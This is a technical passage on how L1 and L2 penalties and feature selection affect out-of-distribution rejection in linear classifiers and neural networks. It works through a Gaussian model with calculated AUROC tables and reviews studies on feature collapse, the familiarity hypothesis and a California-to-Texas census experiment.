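A theorem in *Optimal Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Discriminant Analysis* (Kolar and Liu, 2013) confirms the correction. The paper solves the same kind of problem for two Gaussian classes with any shared covariance. It codes the labels as ±½ when the classes are equally common, and its $\mu$ is the difference between the class means, twice the $\mu$ used here. With the units converted and the covariance set to the identity, its solution has exactly the $\kappa$ above.

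The published formula does fit a different estimator. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes a rule by Cai and Liu that chooses the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values, subject to a limit on how far they may depart from the unpenalised solution. It defines this limit using the within-class covariance. When that covariance is the identity, each weight must lie within λ of the difference between the class means for its feature, so the smallest permitted weight is $(2\mu_j - \lambda)_+$. This is Cheng and colleagues' formula with the weights and λ both doubled.

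The error also hides what happens to the distinguishing feature. With 50,000 shared features, the correct weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{1 + 494\lambda}{7}, \qquad w_{\text{shared}} = \frac{0.01 - 1.99\lambda}{7}$$

until the shared weights reach zero. As λ rises from 0 to 0.005, the weight of the distinguishing feature therefore increases from 0.14 to 0.50, whereas the published formula has it falling slightly. Tibshirani and Wasserman point out that the lasso can make an individual weight larger when features are correlated, even though it always reduces the sum of the absolute weights. Here the distinguishing feature takes over the prediction of the label as the shared features lose weight.

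### Accuracy and AUROC as λ rises

Both formulas give weights proportional to $(1, t\eta, \dots, t\eta)$. The number $t$ is the weight of the shared features relative to their weight in the Bayes classifier. It is 1 without a penalty and 0 once the shared features have gone. In this example,

$$t_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 199\lambda}{1 + 494\lambda}, \qquad t_{\text{published}} = \frac{1 - 100\lambda}{1 - \lambda}$$

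The formulas for AUROC and ID error in the Gaussian model still apply, with new means and a new standard deviation for the logits. With $m = d\eta^2 = 5$, these are

$$a = 1 + tm, \qquad b = tm, \qquad s = \sqrt{1 + t^2 m}$$

for the ID mean, the OOD mean and the common standard deviation. The table gives calculations from the model with $\sigma = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 50{,}000$, not measurements on a trained classifier.

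| t | Correct λ | λ in the published formula | ID error | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.613 | 89.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.0011 | 0.0050 | 1.0% | 0.680 | 84.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.0020 | 0.0070 | 1.9% | 0.717 | 82.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.0027 | 0.0080 | 3.4% | 0.728 | 83.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0036 | 0.0090 | 7.2% | 0.712 | 87.2% |
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 15.9% | 0.635 | 91.8% |

Moderate shrinkage gives a higher AUROC than either no penalty or a penalty strong enough to remove the shared features. AUROC peaks at 0.728 near $t = 0.19$, and a stronger penalty beyond that point worsens both rejection and accuracy. The early part of the curve offers the best trade-off, because going from $t = 1$ to $t = 0.5$ raises AUROC by 0.067 and adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the ID error.

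The claim that the best trade-off lies near $\lambda = \eta$ is therefore roughly right for the published formula, provided that $\lambda$ stays below $\eta$. At $\lambda = \eta$, AUROC is only 0.02 higher than with no penalty, and the ID error is 22 times as large. With the correct weights, the best $\lambda$ is a little over a quarter of $\eta$, and the penalty removes the shared features well before $\lambda$ reaches $\eta$.

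Shrinking the shared features works because it reduces their noise faster than their signal. Their contribution to the mean logit is proportional to $t$, but their contribution to the variance is proportional to $t^2$. At $t = 0.2$, the first falls to a fifth and the second to a twenty-fifth, so the standard deviation falls from 2.45 to 1.10, close to the 1 that the distinguishing feature has alone. The mean OOD logit is still 1, so noise towards zero still often reduces the logit's size. Removing the shared features completely loses that advantage and reduces the noise very little further.

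This also makes shrinking many features better than removing most of them. Keeping all 50,000 features and shrinking them to $t = 0.2$ gives an AUROC of 0.728 and an ID error of 3.4%, compared with 0.666 and 7.9% for the Bayes classifier with only 10,000. The shared features add 1 to the mean logit in both cases, but they add 0.2 to the variance in the larger set and 1 in the smaller set.

In the example meant to support sparsity, the classifier that best rejects out-of-distribution inputs has $\lambda = 0.0027$ and isn't sparse, since none of its 50,001 weights is zero. The L1 penalty helps by changing the relative sizes of the weights, and most of that benefit has disappeared by the time it sets any of them to zero.

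The pattern also holds when the distinguishing feature is stronger. If it averages 2 instead of 1, AUROC is 0.827 without a penalty, about 0.90 at the best λ and 0.855 without the shared features. In the original example, the detector is poor at every λ. Even at the λ with the lowest FPR95, it accepts about 82% of OOD inputs.

These calculations assume that the lasso is fitted to the exact averages of the features. With 10,000 training examples, the estimated average of a shared feature has a standard error of 0.01, as large as the average. A lasso fitted to those examples would drop some shared features and keep others largely by chance, instead of shrinking them all equally.

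Even with unlimited data, the lasso doesn't choose features by whether OOD inputs share them. Kolar and Liu study when it recovers exactly the features that the Bayes classifier uses. In the Gaussian model, these are all 50,001 features, because every shared feature helps to predict the label. By their standard, a penalty that removes the shared features is too strong. It removes them because they are weak, and nothing in the training data indicates that OOD inputs will have them too.

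### The effect of a fixed threshold

Cheng and colleagues use a fixed threshold $\delta$, which exaggerates the benefit of the lasso, just as it exaggerated the harm of shared features. All the logits shrink as λ rises, so fewer inputs of any kind exceed the threshold. The next table uses their formula with $\delta = 2$, except in the last column, which adjusts the threshold at each λ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

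| λ in the published formula | OOD accepted, δ = 2 | ID accepted, δ = 2 | OOD accepted, threshold adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89% | 95% | 89% |
| 0.005 | 63% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.008 | 18% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.010 | 4% | 16% | 92% |

At $\lambda = \eta$, false acceptance has fallen from 89% to 4%, but the detector also rejects 84% of the inputs it should accept. When we adjust the threshold, false acceptance is slightly higher than it was without a penalty. The ID error doesn't reflect these rejections, because it only measures whether the logit has the right sign, not whether the detector accepted the input.

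A fixed threshold also makes the result depend on the scale of the weights. Without a penalty, the correct solution to the training problem is the Bayes classifier with every weight divided by seven. This scaled version makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier and ranks all inputs in the same order, but at $\delta = 2$ it would accept fewer than one in a thousand ID inputs.

### Why an L2 penalty makes no difference here

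The L2 (ridge) penalty rescales all the weights in this model by the same factor, so it does not change AUROC. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) describes the same behaviour for orthonormal features. The features here are correlated, but a short proof gives the same result.

Replace the L1 penalty with $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ and set the derivative to zero:

$$(I + \mu\mu^\top)\,w - \mu + \lambda w = 0$$

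Moving the terms that contain $\mu$ to the right gives

$$(1 + \lambda)\,w = (1 - \mu^\top w)\,\mu$$

The bracket on the right is a single number, so $w$ must be a multiple of $\mu$. Writing $w = c\mu$ and solving for $c$,

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda + \sum_j \mu_j^2} = \frac{1}{7 + \lambda}$$

in the example. The Bayes classifier has weights $\mu$, so ridge multiplies each of its logits by the positive number $c$. The logits keep their signs, and their absolute values keep their order. The ID error therefore stays at 0.7%, AUROC at 0.613 and FPR95 at 89.3%, however large λ is.

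At a fixed threshold, the same penalty would make OOD rejection look better without improving the classifier's ability to tell ID from OOD inputs. Suppose we set the threshold so that the unpenalised classifier accepts 95% of ID inputs and 89% of OOD inputs. A ridge penalty of 7 halves every logit, which reduces these figures to 79% and 66%. A penalty of 21 reduces them to 21% and 11%, so false acceptance is 78 percentage points lower than without the penalty.

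Ridge also keeps the weights proportional to $\mu$ under the logistic loss, which is more common for classifiers than squared error. Any component of $w$ orthogonal to $\mu$ would add noise to the logit without adding information about the label. This would raise both the average loss and the penalty, so the best $w$ has no such component.

This depends on all the features being equally noisy. If feature $j$ has variance $v_j$ within a class, the ridge weights under squared error are proportional to $\mu_j/(v_j + \lambda)$, so a stronger penalty reduces the relative weight of the less noisy features. This would help rejection if the shared features were less noisy and had too much weight, but it could hurt if they were noisier than the distinguishing feature.

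### Choosing λ without OOD data

The best λ for rejection depends on the OOD inputs, which are normally unavailable during training, and accuracy on ID inputs is not a reliable way to choose it. In the Gaussian model, ID error rises steadily with λ, so choosing λ by accuracy would lead to no penalty. With limited training data, some penalty might improve accuracy by reducing the effect of badly estimated weights, but the λ that gives the best accuracy may not be good for rejection. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports a similar mismatch for OOD generalisation, where accuracy on held-out ID data kept rising as an L1-penalised model used more features, while accuracy on shifted data peaked at 101 features.

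These AUROCs show how much the choice can matter. They were calculated for the same classifiers on two kinds of OOD input: those whose shared features all lean towards the same class, as Cheng and colleagues assume, and those whose shared features lean at random.

| t | Correct λ | Shared features lean together | Shared features lean at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.613 | 0.920 |
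| 0.5 | 0.0011 | 0.680 | 0.906 |
| 0.2 | 0.0027 | 0.728 | 0.823 |
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.635 | 0.635 |

If the shared features of OOD inputs lean at random, they help to distinguish these inputs from ID inputs, whose shared features lean together, so any penalty makes rejection worse. The ID distribution is identical in the two cases, so we cannot choose λ from training data, however much we have.

This is a small example of a general limit on OOD detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every OOD distribution is possible, including those that overlap with the ID data, as the Gaussian distributions here do, no algorithm that sees only ID data can approach the best AUROC available to it for all of them. Ruling out overlap isn't always enough. The paper also shows that for fully connected networks, detection without overlap is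 learnable in this sense only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that some cases without overlap remain unlearnable even under a weaker definition of learning. These theorems mean that any method of choosing λ needs an assumption about the OOD inputs, though they don't make every choice equally good.

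In practice, researchers often use a stand-in for the missing data. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, studied this for detectors whose settings apply after training. When they tuned the same detectors on different OOD datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark, FPR95 varied enough to change which detector came out ahead. They then compared three stand-ins that need no OOD dataset:

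- Images of pure Gaussian noise.
- ID images with a small adversarial change, chosen to increase the classifier's error.
- Classes held out from training. They trained copies of the network without a few of its classes and tuned the detector to reject those classes.

Gaussian noise would be a poor choice of data for tuning λ in the linear model. Zero-mean noise leans towards neither class, so it behaves like the OOD inputs whose shared features lean at random. Tuning on it would select $\lambda = 0$, which gives an AUROC of only 0.613 on OOD inputs whose shared features lean together.

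Mondal and colleagues also got poor results from tuning on noise in some experiments. One of their detectors, VRA, has three settings that control how it suppresses, amplifies and caps a network's activations. With a CIFAR-10 network and CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs, VRA's AUROC was 71.8% after tuning on noise, 85.7% after tuning on adversarial images and 86.2% after tuning on held-out classes. Held-out classes gave the best result in 10 of 12 comparisons for VRA across the two CIFAR networks, and in 10 of 12 for a detector with seven settings.

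The results were less consistent for ASH, whose only setting is the share of activations it sets to zero. This setting resembles λ more closely because it also controls sparsity. None of the three stand-ins was reliably best for choosing it. Adversarial images were best on five of the six test sets for CIFAR-10, but noise was best on all five test sets for one of the ImageNet networks.

Held-out classes contain real images, so testing on them would give some indication of whether the shared features of an unfamiliar object tend to favour the same class, which determines the best λ in the linear model. But they come from the same dataset as the training classes, so the results may not apply to OOD inputs from other sources. This test also can't be used for a classifier with only two classes, because holding one out leaves only one to train on.

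Using held-out classes to choose a training penalty would take a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues trained 50 networks, with ten random choices of held-out classes for each of five group sizes. They could reuse those networks for every detector setting because the settings apply after training. A penalty changes the training, so repeating the procedure for ten values of λ would require 500 networks.

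*MetaOOD* (2024) selects a detector for a new task by using language-model features to compare descriptions of that task and earlier ones. The same approach could in principle suggest a λ, but it would need earlier tasks whose OOD inputs resemble those of the new task.

A simpler rule is to set a limit on the loss of ID accuracy and use the strongest penalty within that limit. In the example, a maximum ID error of 1% allows a λ of about 0.0011. This raises AUROC from 0.613 to 0.680 if the shared features lean together, and lowers it from 0.920 to 0.906 if they lean at random. The rule doesn't find the best λ in either case, but here the possible gain is several times the possible loss. A limit of 3.4% would allow the λ that is best when the shared features lean together, but if they lean at random, AUROC would fall by almost 0.10.

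## When feature selection discards the evidence that an input is new

An L1 penalty keeps the features that best predict the label, which may not be the features that separate out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from familiar ones. In the Gaussian model of Cheng and colleagues, these are the same, because the feature that best separates the classes is also the only one that differs in OOD inputs. If OOD inputs instead differ only in the weakly predictive features, the penalty makes rejection worse at every penalty strength.

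### Reversing the Gaussian model

Suppose that OOD inputs keep the strong feature and lose the weak ones:

$$\mu_{\text{OOD}} = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$$

OOD inputs now share the strong feature with ID inputs and differ from them in the 50,000 weak features. For a classifier of cats and dogs, such an input might be a fox that has a dog's muzzle but lacks many small details of a dog's coat and face. The ID distribution is unchanged, so the lasso weights and the ID error at each λ stay the same.

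Only the mean OOD logit changes. With $t$ again the weight of the weak features relative to their weight in the Bayes classifier, and $m = d\eta^2 = 5$,

$$a = 1 + tm, \qquad b = 1, \qquad s = \sqrt{1 + t^2 m}$$

The strong feature adds 1 to both means, so the gap between them, $tm$, comes entirely from the weak features. The table lists values calculated from the earlier AUROC formula with $\sigma = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 50{,}000$, not measurements on a trained classifier.

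| t | Correct λ | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.907 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.0011 | 0.868 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.0020 | 0.798 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0.0027 | 0.728 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.0036 | 0.624 | 91% |
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.500 | 95% |

Without a penalty, the classifier rejects these OOD inputs much better than it rejected the original ones, for which AUROC was 0.613. Every increase in λ makes rejection worse. Once only the strong feature remains, ID and OOD scores have the same mean and spread, so the detector can do no better than chance.

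At $t = 0.2$, AUROC is 0.728 in both the original and the reversed model. The strong feature adds 1 to the mean ID logit at that point, and the weak features together also add 1, so AUROC does not depend on which of the two contributions an OOD input lacks.

If both kinds of OOD input are possible, shrinking the weak features is safer than removing them. Against an equal mix of the two kinds, AUROC is 0.760 without a penalty, 0.774 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.568 with the weak features removed. A mild penalty is a reasonable hedge here, but a penalty strong enough to remove the weak features lowers AUROC on one kind far more than it raises it on the other.

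### Choosing the relevant features takes OOD data

Li and colleagues measured how much a detector could gain from choosing the right features in real networks. They used penultimate-layer features from four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers, and took OOD inputs from three datasets: ImageNet-OOD (objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (photographs of species).

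They first trained a linear classifier to tell ID features from OOD features. An ordinary detector isn't trained on OOD features, so they treat this "oracle" as a proxy for the best any feature-based detector could do. Even the oracle couldn't separate the two cleanly on the harder datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. But some evidence is missing from the features. For example, selecting among the features of their aeroplane, cat and truck network can't recover a difference between cats and dogs that the network never learned.

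They then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would work better with fewer directions in feature space. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which features vary most, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

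In the Gaussian model, irrelevant directions can overwhelm a distance score. The squared distance of an ID input from its class mean is a sum of 50,001 squared noise terms, and this sum has an average of 50,001 and a standard deviation of 316. Losing either the strong feature or all the weak ones raises that average by at most 5. The AUROC of this distance is therefore about 0.50 in both versions of the model, although the unpenalised logit reaches 0.907 in the reversed version.

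The 10-point gain supports part of the case for sparsity, since the detector did better with fewer directions. However, Li and colleagues used OOD data both to compute the components and to decide how many to keep, and their choice didn't transfer to other OOD datasets. For one of the vision transformers, the top 32 components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but clearly worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist.

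The paper also tested two existing scores that discount irrelevant features using ID data alone. One is a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, and the other, ViM, combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of the ID data. On ImageNet-OOD, these scores improved results for the ResNets but barely changed or worsened them for the vision transformers. Choosing components with OOD data gave better results in every case. An L1 penalty has the same limitation, because it too depends only on ID data.

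### Detecting the absence of familiar features

The reversed model is a simple illustration of a more general account of how classifiers reject unfamiliar inputs. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors based on the maximum logit work mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. In the reversed model, OOD inputs get smaller logits because they lack the thousands of weak features that normally support a class. If a penalty removes those features from the classifier, their absence from an input no longer affects the score.

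Dietterich and Guyer support the hypothesis by comparing activations. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many penultimate-layer features had an activation above 1. Images of the six known classes averaged about 10 such features, and images of the other four averaged about 6.

A second experiment tested whether the missing features describe the object or its background. The researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as birds and trains, and used seven other kinds as OOD inputs. They identified the features that respond to the object by blurring it in images of the known classes. For each of 857 OOD images, they calculated how much each feature changed the top logit compared with that feature's average contribution for the predicted class. Nearly all the variation in the top logit came from features that respond to the object and count in favour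 of the class. In the image with the lowest top logit, those features together reduced it by 6.2, and the other object-related features reduced it by 1.3.

If the hypothesis is right, learning more features should improve rejection. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer chose 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and 10 as OOD. They trained one network on the 10 known classes alone and another on those classes plus the remaining 80, whose outputs they ignored when scoring. Training on the extra classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. But those classes also added eight times as many images as the known classes contained, so the improvement could come from more varied features, more data, or both.

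Many features in the second network became more specialised, meaning they were active on fewer images. A network can therefore have many different features but use few of them on any one image. The linear model can't represent the difference between having a feature and using it, because each of its weights applies to every input.

A detector of this kind can also mistake a known object for a new one when blur hides its familiar features. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the objects in the known images but not in the OOD images, AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540. They also expect the detector to miss a new object beside a familiar one, since the familiar object produces a high logit by itself. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes another error, the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a very similar one that it knows.

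### Feature collapse

A network can lose the evidence that an input is new before its final layer weights the features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which a network maps OOD inputs to regions of feature space that ID inputs occupy. Distance and density scores then fail because the two kinds of input are close together in that space.

One remedy limits how much the network $h$ can change the distance between any two inputs:

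$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d\big(h(x_1), h(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

Here $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants, and $d$ is a suitable distance in each space. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the lower limit keeps different inputs from collapsing together, and the upper limit keeps the features from changing too much in response to meaningless noise. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such limits reduce collapse, but that adding input reconstruction to the training objective doesn't prevent it. The same paper cautions that preserving features that don't separate the classes may introduce spurious correlations and hurt performance.

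Collapse is a particular risk when all the training images are of one kind. Every image in a set of colon tissue slides looks like a microscope slide. That fact is useless for telling tissue types apart, but it would be enough to reject a photograph of a house number. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that an idealised form of training discards it. They divide the input $x$ into class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$ that are independent of them, and assume that training chooses a representation $z$ to minimise

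$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term is a cost for everything that $z$ retains about the input, and the second is a reward for information about the label. Domain features are the same throughout the training set, so they add to the cost without earning a reward. The best $z$ that still predicts the label therefore contains no information about them, that is, $I(x_d; z) = 0$.

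This conclusion follows largely from the assumption that training penalises all retained information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not compress so fully, for example because they are over-parameterised or lack regularisation. This complicates Cheng and colleagues' argument for pruning, because removing an over-parameterised network's surplus features may remove the ones that would have revealed a new kind of image.

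Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on 11 datasets, each with one kind of image, such as satellite photographs or playing cards. They trained on two thirds of the classes. The OOD inputs were either images from the remaining classes or images of other kinds, including handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes and chest X-rays. The table gives average FPR95 over ten of the datasets. DINOv2 is a network trained without labels on a broad collection of images, and "fine-tuned" means trained further on the labelled dataset.

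| Network and score | New classes, same kind of image | Other kinds of image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned, nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned, nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned, softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |

The two DINOv2 rows give the clearest evidence that training on labels removes useful information. Both use the same starting network and the same type of score, yet fine-tuning raised false acceptance of other kinds of image from 0.9% to 25.4%. It also reduced false acceptance of new classes by 18 points, so the labels added some useful evidence as well as removing some. In one extreme case, a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue and scored by softmax probability accepted 38% of handwritten digits and 96% of texture photographs.

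The proposed remedy uses both sets of features. A filter first measures the distance from an image to its neighbours in the original DINOv2 features, and rejects the image if it lies farther out than 99% of the training images. A detector based on the fine-tuned network then scores the images that pass. With the ResNet-50 and nearest neighbours, the filter reduced false acceptance of other kinds of image from 25.8% to 2.5% and left false acceptance of new classes almost unchanged. The filter worked poorly on the eleventh dataset, of rocks, because a few odd training images, including one of a marble countertop, made its threshold too loose.

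These results concern rejection and, as Yang and colleagues point out, don't directly measure the information in the features. They also come from ordinary training, so they show that evidence can disappear without a sparsity penalty, but not how much more a penalty would remove.

A follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), measured how many directions the features of such networks use. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate-layer features. On six of eight single-domain datasets, the effective number of directions was about the same as the number of classes, and 64 directions held over 88% of the variance. When the final-layer weights lie in those directions, a change in any other direction has almost no effect on the logits.

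They then trained networks to keep more of the information that doesn't help to predict the label. During training, an extra output had to match the part of DINOv2's features that remains after removing the directions that separate the classes. On images of other kinds, this lowered FPR95 by an average of 12.9 points for nearest neighbours and 11.6 points for the Mahalanobis distance, with no loss of accuracy. Rejection improved because the networks kept this extra information, which a sparsity penalty would tend to remove. However, DINOv2 was trained on a much larger collection of images, and part of the gain may come from that.

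### The case for classifier-based detection

Features learned without labels can have the opposite weakness. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that, under the same idealised compression, training without labels discards all information about the labels if they are independent of what the training task requires. In their example, a network trained on faces without labels makes little use of eyebrows and mouths, so it can't detect a new facial expression. Detection with the original DINOv2 features shows a similar weakness in the table above, accepting 80% of new classes.

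They can also point to how well a plain classifier performs on standard benchmarks. Dietterich and Guyer cite Vaze and colleagues' finding that the maximum logit of a well-trained classifier matches more specialised methods, and it did better than the Mahalanobis distance in their own tests. The table gives AUROC for new classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard |
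| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.454 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

Dietterich and Guyer attribute the difference to feature selection. The maximum logit gives weight only to features that matter for the predicted class, while the Mahalanobis distance uses every feature for every class. Selecting features by label therefore seems to help when the OOD inputs are new classes from a similar source, but the advantage doesn't extend to other kinds of image. In the single-domain tests of Yang and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance with a ResNet-50 accepted 16% of these other images, compared with 39% for the softmax probability and 41% for energy.

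Many errors remain even on standard benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on six OOD datasets and measured an average AUROC of 92% for energy, with an FPR95 of 35%. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 81% and 72%.

Another part of the defence is that better classifiers are usually better detectors. Across 54 ImageNet models, Li and colleagues found that the AUROC of the softmax probability generally rose with accuracy. On ImageNet-OOD, the relationship was weaker above about 75% accuracy, where the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best models had been pretrained on a larger collection that contained the OOD images, so their results are weak evidence of how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD exceeded 5%.

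Collapse itself may help in some settings. In neural collapse, the features of each class gather tightly around their mean late in training, and the class means spread evenly apart. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* reports that stronger neural collapse improves OOD detection but worsens OOD generalisation. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* builds a detector on this geometry, using how closely an input's features align with the final-layer weights and how far they lie from the origin.

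The variety of the training classes may explain part of this disagreement. A classifier of aeroplanes, frogs and ships needs a wider range of features to assign labels than a classifier of tissue types does, and some of those features will respond differently to an unfamiliar image. When Yang and colleagues tried the neural-collapse detector on their single-domain datasets with a ResNet-50, it accepted 36% of images of other kinds and 75% of images from new classes.

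## Linear classifiers fitted to real data

A lasso fitted to limited data chooses among the Gaussian model's shared features largely by chance, because with $n$ training examples and $\sigma = 1$, each estimated average has an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. At 10,000 examples this error is as large as the average, and reducing it to a tenth of the average would take a million examples.

### Selection by chance

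A simple way to calculate the effect is to apply Cheng and colleagues' soft-thresholding formula to the estimated averages, shrinking negative estimates towards zero in the same way as positive ones. The table gives the results for 50,000 shared features and 10,000 training examples.

| λ | Shared features kept | Kept with the wrong sign | ID error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50,000 | 7,900 | 3.5% | 0.583 |
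| 0.01 | 26,100 | 1,100 | 5.8% | 0.636 |
| 0.02 | 8,000 | 70 | 11.4% | 0.665 |
| 0.03 | 1,100 | 2 | 15.2% | 0.642 |

With unlimited data, a λ of 0.01 would remove every shared feature under this formula. Here it keeps about half of them, and it would also keep about a third of any features unrelated to the label.

The classifier with the highest AUROC (about 0.67, compared with 0.728 for unlimited data) drops about four fifths of the shared features. Sparsity is therefore useful here, but shrinking all the estimated shared weights would work better. Multiplying them by 0.2 would give an AUROC of 0.709 and an ID error of 4.6%. Thresholding does worse because the features it keeps are mostly those whose averages the sample happened to overestimate.

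The lasso itself is harder to calculate, because the features also correlate with one another by chance in the sample. But a lasso solution normally has no more non-zero weights than there are training examples. With 10,000 examples, it would drop at least 40,001 of the 50,001 features, however weak the penalty.

### Selection among correlated features

When two features carry nearly the same information, a small difference between them can decide which one the lasso keeps. Suppose a bird's beak and the water behind it are two features, each scaled to have variance one. Their correlations with the label are $r_1$ and $r_2$, with $r_1$ the larger, and their correlation with each other is $\rho$. The lasso uses only the first feature when λ is between

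$$\frac{r_2 - \rho\, r_1}{1 - \rho} \quad \text{and} \quad r_1$$

With $r_1 = 0.62$, $r_2 = 0.60$ and $\rho = 0.95$, this range runs from 0.22 to 0.62. In a sample of 250 examples, the difference between the two correlations has a standard error of about 0.02, so the water could easily have the higher correlation in another sample. An L2 penalty would divide the weight more evenly, because two equal weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight.

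This choice could determine whether a bird classifier confidently labels an image of an empty lake. The following studies of fitted classifiers measure OOD generalisation rather than rejection, so none of them tests whether an L1 penalty makes a linear classifier better at rejecting unfamiliar inputs.

### When sparse rules transfer

The theorem in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* defines overlap on the features of the true rule and the learned rule together, which number at most $2k$ if each rule uses at most $k$. Consider anything that can be described with those features alone and that happens with probability at least $\varepsilon$ in the new distribution. In the training distribution, it must happen with at least $r$ times that probability. The number of training examples needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, is then

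$$m \ge C\,\frac{V + k \log n}{r\,\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\, r\,\varepsilon}$$

Here $n$ is the number of available features, $C$ is a constant, and $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules are on $k$ features. Halving the overlap $r$ roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

Overlap between the training data and the new data on the true rule's features would not be enough to guarantee correct predictions. Suppose the label equals a binary feature $x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ is 0 in all the training data. The rule "$x_1$ differs from $x_2$" fits every training example but is wrong on every new example where $x_2$ is 1. This rule uses only two features, so sparsity alone doesn't rule it out.

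The theorem also assumes that a sparse rule determines every label exactly, which is rarely true of real data. A second version allows for noisy labels but guarantees much less. Even with perfect overlap, it bounds the test error only by the lowest possible training error, plus the lowest combined training and test error of any single rule, plus $\varepsilon$.

### From California to Texas

The same paper tests L1-penalised logistic regression on US Census survey data from 2024, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The training and validation data cover 81,451 people from California, and the shifted test set covers 58,797 from Texas, all in the 30 occupations most common in California. Turning categories such as occupation and birthplace into yes-or-no columns gave 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the features normally used for this task.

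The experiment used 17 penalty strengths on five random splits of the California data. The table gives average results for 12 of the penalties, from strongest to weakest. Accuracy is the mean of the two income groups' accuracies, in per cent.

| Features with non-zero weight | California, training | California, validation | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 82.56 | 82.45 | 81.72 |
| 24 | 85.61 | 85.55 | 84.75 |
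| 52 | 86.85 | 86.74 | 86.08 |
| 75 | 87.51 | 87.42 | 86.67 |
| 102 | 87.64 | 87.54 | 86.81 |
| 164 | 87.75 | 87.62 | 86.79 |
| 311 | 87.93 | 87.72 | 86.54 |
| 449 | 88.03 | 87.73 | 86.24 |
| 604 | 88.08 | 87.72 | 85.42 |
| 672 | 88.08 | 87.67 | 82.89 |
| 701 | 88.08 | 87.65 | 79.00 |
| 702 | 88.08 | 87.63 | 77.29 |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at about 102 features. The paper describes validation accuracy as rising throughout, but in the table it peaks at 449 features and then falls by 0.1 points, which is less than the variation between splits. The guarantee for noisy labels would be of little use here, because if no sparse rule is much better than the fitted ones, it allows an error of about 38% in Texas, where the best model's error was 13%.

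The number of features can't explain all of the fall in accuracy in Texas. Accuracy there drops by 5.6 points when the model goes from 672 features to only 702. A weaker penalty also allows larger weights, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the additional features. How the researchers matched the columns may also have contributed. They filled columns for categories found only in California with zeros in the Texas data, so a model that relied heavily on those columns would lose that information.

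The paper also measures how much the distribution of each feature differed between the states. The largest difference among the features the classifier used increased at around 100 features, close to the peak in Texas accuracy. But the theorem's condition concerns the joint distribution of all the relevant features, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. The paper therefore presents the result as an association between sparsity and OOD performance.

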